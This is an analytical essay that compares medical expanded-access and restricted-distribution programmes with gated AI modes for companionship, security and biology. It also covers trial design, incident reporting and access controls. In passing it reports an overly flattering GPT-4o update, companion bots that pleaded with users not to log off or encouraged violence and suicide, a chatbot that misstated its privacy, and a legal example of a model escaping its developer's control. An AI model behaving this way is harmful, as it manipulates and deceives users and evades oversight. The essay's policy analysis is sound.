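Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood donated by people who have recovered from an infection. It contains antibodies that might help someone who is still ill. Doctors had used it against various diseases for more than a century, mostly without good trials. In March 2020 they began requesting it for patients with Covid-19, and one New York institution obtained 45 emergency approvals in two weeks.

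The FDA and hospitals could not keep handling requests one at a time, so the Mayo Clinic, a large American medical centre, opened a national program on 3 April with federal funding. The clinic planned to enrol 5,000 patients but had enrolled 105,717 by 23 August, of whom about 95,000 received plasma.

The program was very successful at getting a treatment to people. *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States* (Senefeld, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports that any licensed doctor could join, one ethics board covered every hospital, and the consent form came in eight languages. The program did not exclude people for being pregnant or in prison, as trials often do. Almost every hospital region in the country took part. The organisers added clinical questions as the program grew, but simplified the forms when infections surged so that busy hospitals could keep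 up.

The program also produced useful safety data. Fewer than 1% of patients had a serious adverse event such as a severe allergic reaction or lung injury. The organisers counted transfusion reactions that began within six hours. When someone has trouble breathing an hour after a transfusion, the transfusion is an obvious possible cause.

Deaths were much harder to interpret. About 25% of the patients died within 30 days, but Covid-19 was already killing many people in hospital. Researchers could not have told from the program's death rate alone whether plasma had saved some patients or slowly made some worse.

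### What the antibody levels suggested

The organisers tried to make up for the missing comparison group by comparing patients who received plasma with different antibody levels. These levels varied widely between donors, and at first hospitals had no practical way to measure them before using the plasma. If plasma worked, patients who happened to get more antibodies should have done better.

They did. Researchers later measured the antibodies given to 3,082 patients who had each received one unit. Self, Stewart and colleagues (2021), in *Passive Immunity Trial for Our Nation (PassITON)*, report the deaths within 30 days:

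| Antibody level | Died within 30 days |
|---|---|
| High | 22.3% |
| Medium | 27.4% |
| Low | 29.6% |

In *The emergency use authorization for COVID‐19 convalescent plasma reduced mortality*, Paneth, Casadevall and Joyner (2023), three of the program's researchers, argue that this evidence was very unlikely to be biased because nobody knew the plasma's antibody level at the time of treatment. They add that the FDA ran its own analysis with a different antibody test and got nearly the same result.

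This rules out one kind of bias, since doctors couldn't have saved the strongest plasma for the patients most likely to live. But antibody levels may also have varied by place and date. If donors in one city had unusually strong plasma, and hospitals there had also become better at treating Covid-19, their patients would have done better even if the plasma had no effect. The comparison also left out people who received no plasma, so it could show that strong plasma was better than weak plasma, but not that it was better than none. If weak plasma was slightly harmful, strong plasma might have had no benefit.

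On 23 August 2020 the FDA issued an emergency use authorisation, which let doctors give plasma to hospital patients without applying for permission. The agency cited the program's results, along with a small Chinese trial and a Dutch trial that had stopped early. It said that plasma with high antibody levels might help and that it still wanted more randomised trials. The expanded access program stopped enrolling the same day.

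### What the randomised trials found

The largest trial was RECOVERY, a British study that randomly assigned about 11,500 hospital patients to plasma or usual care. In both groups, 24% died within 28 days. This was fairly clear evidence that plasma did not reduce deaths among hospital patients, and it came from a trial with roughly a ninth as many people as the American program enrolled. Two smaller trials, in India and Argentina, had also found no benefit in hospital patients.

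Paneth and colleagues don't accept RECOVERY's result. They point out that 494 people in its plasma group never received plasma. This is true of fewer than 9% of that group, though, so it can't explain much. If plasma had cut deaths by a third among everyone who got it, the group's death rate would have been about

24% × (0.09 + 0.91 × 0.67) ≈ 17%,

which a trial of that size would easily have distinguished from 24%.

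Their other objection, about timing, is much better. Antibodies should help most in the first days of an infection, before patients make their own, but RECOVERY enrolled people who had been ill for up to two weeks. A trial in Argentina gave antibody-rich plasma to older people with mild illness within 72 hours of their first symptoms. Of those given plasma, 16% developed severe breathing problems, compared with 31% of those given a placebo. The trial had only 160 patients, but Paneth and colleagues cite a second outpatient trial in which early plasma reduced hospital admissions.

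Plasma may well work when doctors give it early. But the best evidence for this comes from randomised trials in outpatients, and the expanded access program did not admit outpatients. By 2022, treatment guidelines recommended against plasma for some patients and did not settle whether others should receive it.

### Could the hospitals have run a trial?

The fifth condition for expanded access is that it must not get in the way of trials. To see whether the plasma program had, Gustafson, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Estimated Clinical Trial Capacity of Sites Participating in the COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma*, checked what else its 2,239 sites were doing:

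| What the site had started | Sites | Share of all sites |
|---|---|---|
| A randomised trial of any drug or biological product in the two years before the pandemic | 1,018 | 45.5% |
| A randomised trial of a Covid-19 treatment before the emergency authorisation | 378 | 16.9% |
| A randomised trial of convalescent plasma before the authorisation | 78 | 3.5% |

The program's organisers replied to such criticism in 2021. They said that most participating facilities "would never have been part of a clinical trial", and that early in the pandemic researchers lacked antibody tests and reliable supplies of standardised plasma. Outbreaks also moved around the country, so a hospital might open a trial just as it ran out of patients.

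Gustafson and colleagues partly agree. Nearly half of the sites had not started any trial in the two years before the pandemic, and without the program their patients would probably have received no plasma. But hundreds of other sites were able to run randomised trials of Covid-19 treatments during the same months. The study can't establish how many of the 105,717 patients were at those sites, and some of the sites may have been busy testing other drugs. Even so, a small fraction of the patients would have been enough for a trial as large as RECOVERY.

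Paneth and colleagues say the emergency authorisation may have encouraged trials. They count two randomised plasma trials before it and 18 between then and September 2021. However, the first period covers only the opening months of the pandemic and the second covers more than a year, so many of the 18 would probably have happened anyway.

### When access data are good enough

Data from expanded access have helped some drugs win approval. Polak, Cucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Evidence from Expanded Access Use of Rare Disease Medicines*, report that American or European regulators had relied at least partly on such data for 49 approvals up to 2018. Nearly two-thirds were for treatments with the special status given to rare-disease medicines. The table combines their examples with the FDA's.

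| Drug | What it treats | Data from expanded access | What the data contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucarpidase | Toxic levels of methotrexate, a cancer drug, in people with poor kidney function | Blood samples before and after treatment | The main evidence |
| Uridine triacetate | Overdose of, or severe reaction to, certain cancer drugs | 135 patients in two studies, 97% of whom survived | The main evidence |
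| Cholic acid | Rare inherited disorders of bile production | 85 patients in two programs | All the evidence |
| Dinutuximab | High-risk neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer | 793 patients | Safety data, alongside a randomised trial of 226 |

Glucarpidase, a drug designed to break down methotrexate, shows why a comparison group isn't always necessary. Patients whose kidneys are failing clear methotrexate slowly, so if the level in their blood falls sharply just after they receive glucarpidase, little else could have caused the drop. Each patient's earlier blood sample serves as the comparison. The plasma program had no comparison like this, because patients with Covid-19 recovered or died over several weeks for many different reasons.

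With dinutuximab, the randomised trial had already established whether the drug worked. The expanded access patients mattered because there were three and a half times as many of them as trial patients, which gave the FDA a better chance of seeing uncommon side effects.

Expanded access can also provide practical information that a trial can't. British officials estimating the cost of ipilimumab, a skin cancer drug dosed by body weight, had data on only 55 British patients from the main trial. Data from 258 others, who had received the drug through expanded access, suggested that patients would need fewer small vials than the trial implied, which lowered the estimated cost.

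### Making data a condition of access

Under France's early access scheme, *accès précoce*, a company can supply an unapproved drug only if it agrees to collect data under an official protocol. According to *An approach to data collection in compassionate use/managed access* (Sarp, Reichenbach and Aliu, 2022), the protocol covers side effects, signs that the drug works, how doctors use it, and what kind of patients receive it. The company can use the results later when it asks the French health system to pay for the drug. France also pays for treatment during early access, which gives companies a good reason to agree to collect the data.

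Some other countries restrict or forbid data collection. Austria does not allow systematic collection of safety and effectiveness data when doctors treat a named patient, and Sweden told Polak and colleagues that it allows no data collection at all. France itself usually doesn't let manufacturers collect data under its separate route for individual patients. The worry is that collecting data turns a desperate patient into a research subject and adds work for the doctor. But if nobody records what happened, the next patient takes the same risk with no better information.

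Novartis, the drug company that employs Sarp and colleagues, tries to keep the burden small. When doctors request more of certain drugs, they see up to five short questions about the patient on the company's website. For sickle cell disease, one question is how many painful crises the patient has managed at home in the past six months. Doctors can answer from their ordinary records without extra tests, and Novartis does not make further supply depend on the answers.

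Doctors ask for more of a drug only if they think it is helping, so patients who died, got worse or gave up never reach the second set of questions. The answers will therefore look good even if the drug is useless, a weakness that Sarp and colleagues acknowledge.

### Do bad outcomes sink a drug?

Drug companies' fear that bad outcomes will count against a drug rests on very few cases. The FDA's two clinical holds over adverse events in expanded access came in ten years, among 1,033 commercial development programs whose drugs had gone to patients this way:

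2 ÷ 1,033 ≈ 0.2%.

One of the two holds was partial and applied only to a specific group of patients, and the FDA eventually lifted both. In the same decade, 7.9% of all commercial programs were on hold at some point for any reason. The agency also reviewed 15 letters in which it had declined to approve a new cancer drug. Ten cited a lack of effectiveness and five cited flawed trials, but none cited expanded access.

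FDA reviewers know that these patients are often sicker than people in trials and may be taking several other treatments, so they don't automatically blame the drug. However, the record covers only companies that agreed to supply a drug. Companies with the most worrying drugs may have refused, so the rate could be higher if every company agreed. A small company with one product might also reasonably fear even a short delay.

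Clearer guidance from the FDA has helped somewhat. Citeline's *Expanded Access Program Improving, But Sponsor Concerns Linger*, a trade-press account of a later government audit, reports that many of the people interviewed found the new wording useful but some still worried. At a meeting covered in Citeline's *Expanded Access Data Can Support Approval Decisions, US FDA Says*, an FDA official named Temple told companies that "if your drug is toxic, you really want to know."

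Right to Try was meant to ease the same fear. The Act forbids the FDA from using a patient's outcome to delay a drug's approval or make it less likely, unless the company asks the FDA to consider the outcome or a senior official decides that it is critical to judging the drug's safety and justifies this in writing.

The second exception biases the evidence in the company's favour, because the company can put forward patients who did well, while those who did badly usually can't count against it. Congress accepted this to remove a danger that had materialised in about one program in 500. It also gave up some of what can be learned from treating these patients, since GAO's *Investigational New Drugs* (2017) reports that expanded access has sometimes revealed rare side effects that trials had missed.

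### What a developer's logs can show

An AI developer usually has much better records than the FDA gets from a doctor's closing letter. The developer of a companion mode can see when someone started using it, how many hours they spent on it, what they talked about, and whether they tried to leave and came back.

These logs are most useful for finding harm that happens inside the conversation. If a model encourages someone to hurt themselves, or writes a sexual scene involving a child, the evidence is in the text. The cause is fairly easy to identify, as it is when a patient has a bad reaction an hour after a transfusion.

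Logs are much worse at showing what happens in the user's life. Someone who stops using an AI companion may have found a partner, switched to a rival service or gone into hospital, and the log would look the same in each case. Similarly, the developer of a security mode can see that its model wrote code to break into a network, but often can't see where the user ran the code or whether the network's owner had agreed.

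A developer could fill some of these gaps by asking users how they are doing. But if it surveys only current users, it will repeat the Novartis problem and hear mainly from people who like the mode. It would also need to contact people who left, and probably pay them to answer.

Privacy limits what developers can learn about the effects on users, especially where the information would be most useful. To find out whether erotic chat makes people dependent, a developer has to analyse some of its users' most private conversations. It can reduce the intrusion by having software sort conversations into categories and showing staff only the totals, but this makes it harder to check whether the software sorted the conversations correctly or to follow one person for six months. Deleting conversations quickly protects users from leaks, but it also destroys the record of any slow change in those users.

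A sensible compromise would be to ask some users for permission to link their usage to a few survey answers over time. Those who agreed would not be typical, but the developer could at least compare their usage with everyone else's to see how much they differed.

### Incident reports

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These incidents include deaths and serious damage to someone's health. The Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026.

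Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. These incidents include a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, or a catastrophe that kills dozens of people. Developers do not have to report that a user has slowly lost touch with friends.

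Both laws resemble the medical duty to report serious, unexpected reactions quickly. Neither requires anything like the final report that a doctor must send the FDA on every patient, including those who had no problems. Without such reports, a regulator might learn that ten users of a mode had attempted suicide, but not how many people had used it or how many attempts to expect among similar people who hadn't used it. Ten attempts among 5,000 users would be much more alarming than ten among 5 million.

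The reports also depend on someone linking the harm to the model, and a hospital treating a patient after a suicide attempt may have no way to make that link.

### Letting chance decide who goes first

A developer can create the comparison group that the plasma program lacked. Suppose 20,000 adults apply for a companion mode. The developer picks 10,000 at random to start now and asks the other 10,000 to wait three months. Just before the second group starts, it surveys everyone. If 900 people in the first group and 600 in the second have largely stopped seeing their friends, the estimated effect of getting access is

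(900 − 600) ÷ 10,000 = 3 percentage points.

About 600 people in the first group would have withdrawn from their friends anyway. A developer that looked only at its users would have seen 900 lonely people and had no way to tell how many the mode had affected.

For this to work, the developer must count everyone it offered access, including those who never opened the mode. If it counted only the heavy users, it would lose the benefit of randomising, because the waiting group includes people who would never have become heavy users.

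A random delay is easier to justify for AI companions than for cancer drugs, because three months without a companion mode will rarely do lasting harm. If staff can't check every applicant at once, some people have to wait anyway, and a lottery is at least as fair as serving whoever applied first. A delay is harder to justify for security work, where it could leave a hospital's network exposed. The developer could exempt urgent cases and randomise the rest.

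The method may understate harm, because people in the waiting group can use a rival's companion in the meantime. The comparison ends once they get access, so a three-month wait is too short to detect dependence that takes a year to develop. Randomizing access also provides little information about very rare disasters, such as one approved user in 50,000 attacking a power grid. Monitoring and incident reports are better suited to those.

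The developer also has to measure the right outcome. Before OpenAI released an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it gave the new version to a small share of users and compared them with others. OpenAI said these users seemed to like it. The comparison probably measured that correctly, but whether people like a flattering chatbot is a poor indicator of whether it is good for them.

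### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is trying a more cautious way to learn from early users. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from a company called Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The system may choose only from a short list of creams and similar treatments for the skin. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of supervision:

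| Prescriptions | What doctors do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve each one before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Review each one afterwards |
| After that | Check a sample every week |

No results appear to be public yet, which is unsurprising after two months.

The order makes sense because doctors can catch the worst mistakes before they reach anyone, and by the time they switch to checking afterwards, they should know what kinds of mistakes the system makes. Acne creams are also a good place to start, since a patient who gets the wrong one will usually have time to stop using it.

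But even if doctors find no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be around 3%. Reviewers may also become less careful after seeing dozens of reasonable prescriptions in a row. Utah could test for this by adding a few deliberately wrong ones during the first stage, when a doctor has to approve each prescription and somebody could withdraw the fakes before they reached a pharmacy.

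The doctors' reviews will mainly show whether they agree with the AI's choices. Somebody would have to follow patients for a few months to find out whether their skin improves, and Utah would need a comparison group to find out whether it improves more than it would have with an ordinary appointment. Assigning patients at random would be fairly easy because acne is common, the treatments are mild and many people are willing to wait.

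## Where does the comparison with medicine fail?

Utah can use medicine's methods directly because its AI system prescribes medicines. But some of the reasoning behind expanded access doesn't apply to a companion mode or a tool for breaking into networks.

### Who has proposed drug rules for AI?

Several people have proposed regulating AI the way governments regulate drugs, but the published proposals mostly concern the general rule that a company must show its product is safe before selling it. Nobody appears to have published a proposal that models a gated AI mode on the exceptions to that rule, such as expanded access or Right to Try, so that comparison is an inference from how the medical rules work.

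AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives a good reason to copy the general rule of requiring approval before sale. A drug company has to take the FDA seriously because it can't sell a drug without approval, whereas a rich technology firm can simply budget for fines. *Certified Safe* (2024) also recommends that governments seriously consider requiring approval for the most advanced models, after some preparatory steps.

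In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell say they think a simple version of drug approval would fit advanced AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are, and the harms may spread beyond the user.

Bernstein (2026) makes the proposal closest to gated modes in *From Bans to Recalls*. Companies would have to prove a new AI companion safe before launching it, and regulators could recall companions already on the market. Bernstein points out that so-called bans on companions for children would work like recalls, since a company could redesign the product and bring it back. Public Citizen, a consumer group, has asked the FDA to require at least two randomised trials of any chatbot that offers psychotherapy, according to its publication *Worst Pills, Best Pills*.

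If Bernstein's rule became law, an unapproved companion would be in much the same position as an unapproved drug. The obvious counterpart to expanded access would then be a legal route for adults who wanted the companion before its approval. For now, the comparison is looser and fails in several places.

### Consent stops at the user

Security and biology modes can endanger strangers, and a user can't consent to harm on their behalf. For these modes, this defeats the main argument for expanded access, that the person bearing the risk has accepted it. Some of the procedure is still useful, such as checking applicants, reporting harm and being able to stop access. But licensing schemes for dangerous goods have the same features and don't depend on consent, so they are a better model.

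Companion modes can also harm people other than the user. Bernstein cites cases in which companion bots encouraged users to commit violence against others. A developer has to prevent such encouragement in every mode.

### Users with other options

Most people who want a gated mode do not need it to survive. This difference matters less than it may seem, because adults are allowed to take many risks without proving a need.

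Users of a higher-risk AI mode usually have less to gain than patients in expanded access programs, so less risk is reasonable. A one in ten chance of serious harm might be worth taking for a drug that could add two years to a patient's life, but not for more explicit conversation. Most users can also wait for a trial, which removes the excuse for acting on thin evidence. A gated mode should therefore meet a higher safety standard than an expanded access drug, with exceptions for urgent security work.

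### A product that keeps changing

An AI companion adapts to its user in every conversation without anyone deciding that it should. It may remember what the user said last month and express needs of its own. Two people who agreed to the same mode may end up with quite different products, and an update can change both products overnight. A drug treatment can also change after it starts. KJ's doctors tripled his dose between his first and second infusions, but they did so deliberately and watched what happened.

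Carpenter and Ezell raise the difficulty of defining the product. A trial of one version of a model may reveal little about the next, so evidence goes out of date. This only changes how an opt-in program should be designed. Regulators already handle a mild form of the problem with flu vaccines, which manufacturers alter to match new strains without repeating all the original trials. A developer could similarly tie its evidence to a particular version and test again after a substantial change. Deciding what counts as substantial is harder, because a small adjustment to a model's tone might matter more to a lonely user than a large improvement in its programming ability.

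### Shared and stolen access

Medicine that patients give away or sell, or that someone steals, eventually runs out, but a whole criminal group can use a stolen AI login until somebody notices. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of how well AI models refuse dangerous biology requests, lists shared logins and faked credentials among the obstacles to giving verified researchers more access. Another obstacle is that confirming who someone is doesn't reveal what they intend to do.

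The comparison still holds here too, but the design has to change, because a developer has to keep checking users after admitting them. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, report that several experts they interviewed thought even simple monitoring would help, such as tracking the number and pattern of a user's queries. The heaviest users could then face further checks.

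The most likely unauthorized user of a companion mode is a child using a parent's account. An initial identity check can't prevent this. OpenAI stops age prediction once an adult has verified their age, so it also loses a way of noticing that a 13-year-old is now using the account.

### When anyone can download a substitute

Some developers release their models openly, so that anyone can download and run them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that judged 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools to have high potential for misuse. Of these, 61.5% were fully open, which makes

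0.23 × 0.615 ≈ 14%

of the top tools both dangerous and free to download. Another study it cites found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 tools. A developer can't take back an open release, and as Carter and Butchello note, users can remove the protections built into it.

When similar open models are available, there is less reason to refuse an applicant, who can use one of those instead. Screening also does less to stop attackers, who have the same option. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a set of proposals for sharing AI security tools, acknowledges that attackers may use open models nearly as capable as the best ones, steal a better model or build their own. It concludes that developers should equip defenders quickly, because refusing everybody leaves honest organisations exposed to attackers who have the tools anyway.

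A gate's value therefore depends on how far the gated model is ahead of open models. If open models will catch up in six months, defenders get about six months to find and repair weaknesses first. After that, the gate mostly inconveniences honest users, though it may still stop attackers who lack the skill or the computers to run an open model themselves. Open models defeat the case for a gate only where they already offer an equally good and convenient substitute. Otherwise, they are a reason to give the gate an expiry date.

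For a companion mode, the worry is that rejected users will turn to a less careful service, as patients did with ddC.

### An exception to the developer's own rule

Expanded access is an exception to a law, whereas a gated mode is usually an exception to a company's own policy, and the company can change either the policy or the exception. It could make the default mode stricter and sell the old version as a privilege, or relax the default and remove the gate. A drug company can't do this because the FDA decides what it may sell.

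The US government has recently begun vetting the most advanced AI models. The Cato Institute argued in July 2026 that this may amount to an FDA for AI in practice. It objected that the government has evaluated models, kept them off the market and let them return without outsiders knowing what had made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. The vetting applies to whole models, and nobody has to approve a particular companion mode or applicant.

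The lack of an outside body to approve higher-risk AI modes doesn't invalidate the comparison, because a legislature could create one. Until then, a developer can copy the steps of expanded access but shouldn't claim the credibility that comes from needing outside approval.

### Alcohol and dangerous materials

Alcohol sales are the simplest alternative to the medical model. The seller checks that the customer is an adult and in many places must refuse someone who is already drunk, but doesn't ask why they want a drink. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (2026) considers a similarly light approach for wellbeing tools, contrasting drug regulation with the American rules for nutritional supplements, which companies can generally sell without first proving to the FDA that they work.

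The alcohol model respects adults' choices and costs little. But nobody yet knows the effects of using an AI companion for five years, whereas people have known alcohol's effects for thousands of years. Unlike alcohol, a companion can also learn which of a user's worries will keep them coming back.

Licences for dangerous materials start from the risk to other people. For example, companies that make DNA to order ask for little more than an institutional affiliation when the sequence is harmless. If the sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, they often ask for documents about the institution and a signature from its biosafety officer.

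In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose three levels of customer checks for biological AI, modelled on banks' rules against money laundering. They argue that customers need checking because checking requests doesn't work well enough in biology. Nobody can reliably predict what a newly designed protein will do, so a filter may not recognise a dangerous one.

Carter and Butchello's framework for biological tools also considers whether the user gets a copy of the model or only sends requests to one that the developer hosts:

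| Risk of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The developer can require less of people who use a hosted version because it can monitor their use and end their access. Carter and Butchello worry that tests of legitimacy favour scientists at rich, established institutions, especially over scientists in poorer countries. Hosting also helps with this problem, since a small laboratory may lack the computers or expertise to run the model itself.

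*Structured access* (2022) proposed controlling access to AI generally, instead of either publishing a model or withholding it. It addressed the objection that this gives developers too much power. One answer was that governments could regulate decisions about access, or that developers could hand those decisions to somebody else. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) set out three tiers, with anonymous use of deliberately limited systems at the bottom and vetted organisations at the top. It warns against using fears about the most powerful systems to restrict access to harmless ones.

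*Asymmetry by Design* differs most from expanded access because it would have developers look for users, whereas in medicine a doctor has to ask for the drug. Under the paper's proposal, "differential access", a developer would promote low-risk security tools widely, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few defenders. The developer would give priority to organisations whose work protects many others, such as software suppliers.

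In its most restrictive example, a government or other operator would keep the model and use it to stage attacks on organisations that wanted their defences tested. The client would learn its weaknesses without using the model, so there would be no client login to steal. Medicine has no close equivalent, because a patient has to take the drug to benefit from it.

### The clozapine registry

The third rival model, the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), comes from medicine itself. The FDA uses it to restrict some drugs even after approving them. Doctors, pharmacies and patients may all have to enrol before a patient can get the drug. In one respect, a REMS resembles a gated AI mode more closely than expanded access does, because it can cover tens of thousands of people under standard rules.

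Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that other drugs haven't controlled. It can also destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. Six months after clozapine arrived in Finland in 1975, 17 patients had this reaction and eight died. The FDA approved the drug in 1989 with a registry. Under a later FDA safety program (REMS), a pharmacist could not dispense clozapine until the registry had the patient's blood test result.

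In November 2024, FDA advisers voted 14 to 1 to end the requirement. They had heard that delays caused by the registry led to worse symptoms, hospital stays and some suicide attempts, according to *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia*. The program ended on 13 June 2025. The FDA (2025) explained that the danger remains and doctors should keep testing patients' blood, but that doctors now understand the risk well enough for clozapine's printed warnings to suffice.

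In the national survey reported in *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*, two-thirds of respondents thought the clozapine registry's advantages outweighed its disadvantages. But the question went only to doctors who already prescribed clozapine, so it missed those the paperwork had discouraged. A developer that asks only approved users whether its approval process is reasonable will likewise miss the people the process discouraged.

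The effect of ending the registry is uncertain. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 201,335 American adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. New clozapine prescriptions averaged 9.9 per 10,000 patients a month before the FDA announced the change in February 2025, and 15.0 afterwards. The rate climbed to 26.5 by April 2026, with no sudden jump.

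The rate rose sharply even though the average number of new clozapine patients each month fell from 154 to 140. This happened because the number of patients who could have started the drug fell much faster in these records, apparently by about 40%. If the patients who disappeared from the data were unlikely to start clozapine anyway, the rate could have risen with little change in what doctors did. The share of patients taking the drug rose from 6% to 7%, although an estimated 20–30% of people with schizophrenia might benefit from it. The registry was probably one of several obstacles, and the blood tests remain another. The study did not measure whether more patients developed dangerous infections.

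### The fentanyl program

A second REMS failed in the opposite way, by letting too many people get the drugs it covered. These were fast-acting forms of the powerful opioid fentanyl that patients absorb through the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them only for sudden bouts of cancer pain in people already taking opioids around the clock. Any dose can stop a person's breathing if their body isn't used to opioids.

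From March 2012, prescribers and pharmacists had to complete training, and patients had to sign an agreement. Rollman, Heyward and colleagues reviewed 4,877 pages of FDA documents about the program for *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019). The training seemed to have worked, since 87% of the prescribers surveyed after a year knew that the drugs were unsafe for people without opioid tolerance.

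In insurance records, however, 12,916 of the 25,322 patients who received the drugs (51%) did not appear to be tolerant. A later analysis put the share between 34.6% and 55.4%, depending on the product. Only about one in 20 of the prescribers contacted had answered the surveys, so those who did may have been unusually careful. Others may have known the rule and ignored it.

The manufacturers were responsible for catching violations. In the same years, they reported finding no prescriptions to patients without tolerance, and they removed no prescriber from the program. The FDA kept asking for more data and concluded only in December 2017 that the program was not meeting its overall goal.

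The program did have some effect. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, studied patients in Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans. Prescribing dropped by 26.7% when the program began but started rising again about a year later. The share of first prescriptions that went to patients without known tolerance was about 30% before the program, fell by about six percentage points when it began, and continued to decline. These figures are lower than the manufacturers' partly because the researchers counted only first prescriptions and looked back as far as 90 days for earlier opioid use.

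An early change to the paperwork is particularly relevant to AI. Doctors originally had to state, "My patient is opioid tolerant." After some doctors and the manufacturers complained that the requirements restricted clinical judgment, the FDA replaced this with a statement that the doctor understood what opioid tolerance meant. A doctor could truthfully sign the new version for a patient who had never taken an opioid.

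AI developers can make the same mistake. A security tester who ticks a box that says "I understand that I need the network owner's permission" hasn't claimed to have that permission. Evidence of permission for a named network would be much better.

The FDA eventually imposed a similar requirement for fentanyl. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers*, changes approved in December 2020 required doctors to document tolerance with every outpatient prescription and pharmacies to verify it. By September 2024 fewer than 150 patients were still taking the drugs, and the manufacturers stopped making them, though the FDA had not asked them to.

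### Which model fits which risk?

Licences for dangerous materials, combined with the active search for defenders that *Asymmetry by Design* recommends, are the best model for security and biology modes. Licensing rightly depends on what the applicant will do to other people. These modes can borrow the reporting duties of expanded access, but not its central justification.

For companion and erotic modes, the best long-term model is ordinary adult freedom. Expanded access is more useful at the beginning, before the risks have been measured, because it lets some people use a mode early on condition that somebody records what happens to them. If the mode proves about as risky as other things adults do for pleasure, the developer should drop the extra checks and keep only the age limit and a warning. If it proves much riskier, the developer should redesign or withdraw it.

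Restricted distribution is harder to recommend as a complete model for either kind of mode. It works best when there is one known danger and a good test for it, as with clozapine and blood counts. No comparable test predicts whether someone will become dependent on chatbots. Even for clozapine, the burden of the restrictions eventually seemed to outweigh their benefit.

### Are gates paternalistic?

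A 25-year-old can buy whisky or an erotic novel with at most an ID check. Making the same person take a quiz and wait a day before flirting with a chatbot seems insulting. This process also creates records of an interest many people would rather keep private.

Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, makes a related argument against regulating mental health chatbots as medical devices. It argues that they are more like educational tools than therapists, and that regulation would make them more expensive and harder to get. It cites a ten-week study by the developers of one such chatbot, Ash, in which 72% of users reported feeling less lonely. That percentage alone can't show that Ash made them less lonely. But if the chatbot does help, a restriction that keeps people from using it does harm, as the clozapine registry apparently did.

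This objection is mostly right about modes that endanger only their users, but a gate doesn't have to overrule anyone. An age check protects children, and a limit on hours of use leaves the decision with users if they can change it. While the risks are unknown, a developer can reasonably require more checks than a wine merchant does, provided that it has to justify the extra ones again as evidence comes in. The objection doesn't apply to gates on security or biology modes, which exist to protect other people.

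### Does opting in excuse an unsafe product?

Critics on the other side would say that a gate lets the developer release something harmful, collect a signature and blame the user. Bernstein doesn't discuss opt-in modes for adults, but the argument in *From Bans to Recalls* tends to support this objection, since it puts the duty to prove safety on the company. The fentanyl program shows that the danger is real. After five years it had enrolled 42,164 patients, and its paperwork made it look much more controlled than it was.

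The best answer is to limit what consent can cover, so that accepting the risk of attachment doesn't excuse a known fault. If users would be just as happy with the mode without a particular harm, the developer should remove it, whatever the consent form says. The risk of attachment is hard to separate from the purpose of a romantic companion, but users don't need a companion that pleads with them not to log off or encourages them to kill themselves.

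Developers may not do this voluntarily, because pleading with users keeps them talking. Bernstein argues that a company that makes its companion less addictive will lose users to competitors that don't. That is a good reason to put the minimum standard in law, where it would bind every company.

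## What would a gated mode built on this record look like?

Suppose a developer wants to offer adults a companion mode that allows more intense emotional and sexual conversation than its default assistant does. The design here is an illustration that no company has adopted. Its dates and thresholds are assumptions that another designer could reasonably change, but only before the first user is admitted.

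### Before anyone gets in

The developer would first list the people the mode could harm, because users can consent only for themselves. The list would include users who become dependent, partners and children they neglect, minors who get past the age check, and real people whom users depict in sexual scenes. The mode should exclude sexual scenes about real people, because vetting the user does not protect the person depicted.

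The list should also cover harm from the conversation records. The companion service Character.AI went bankrupt in 2026. Its privacy policy seemed to allow it to sell at least some chats, but its chatbot had told users who asked that it was a "safe, confidential space", according to a court filing quoted in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026). By December an anonymous bidder was offering $10 million for the platform and nearly all its data, including chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general objected. The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

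The states also feared that a buyer could reverse the limits on minors that Character.AI had adopted voluntarily, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The developer's contract with users should therefore bind any later owner to the same limits and promise to delete the chats if the mode closes. A bankruptcy court might not enforce every such promise, so it is safest to keep only the chats that the safety work requires.

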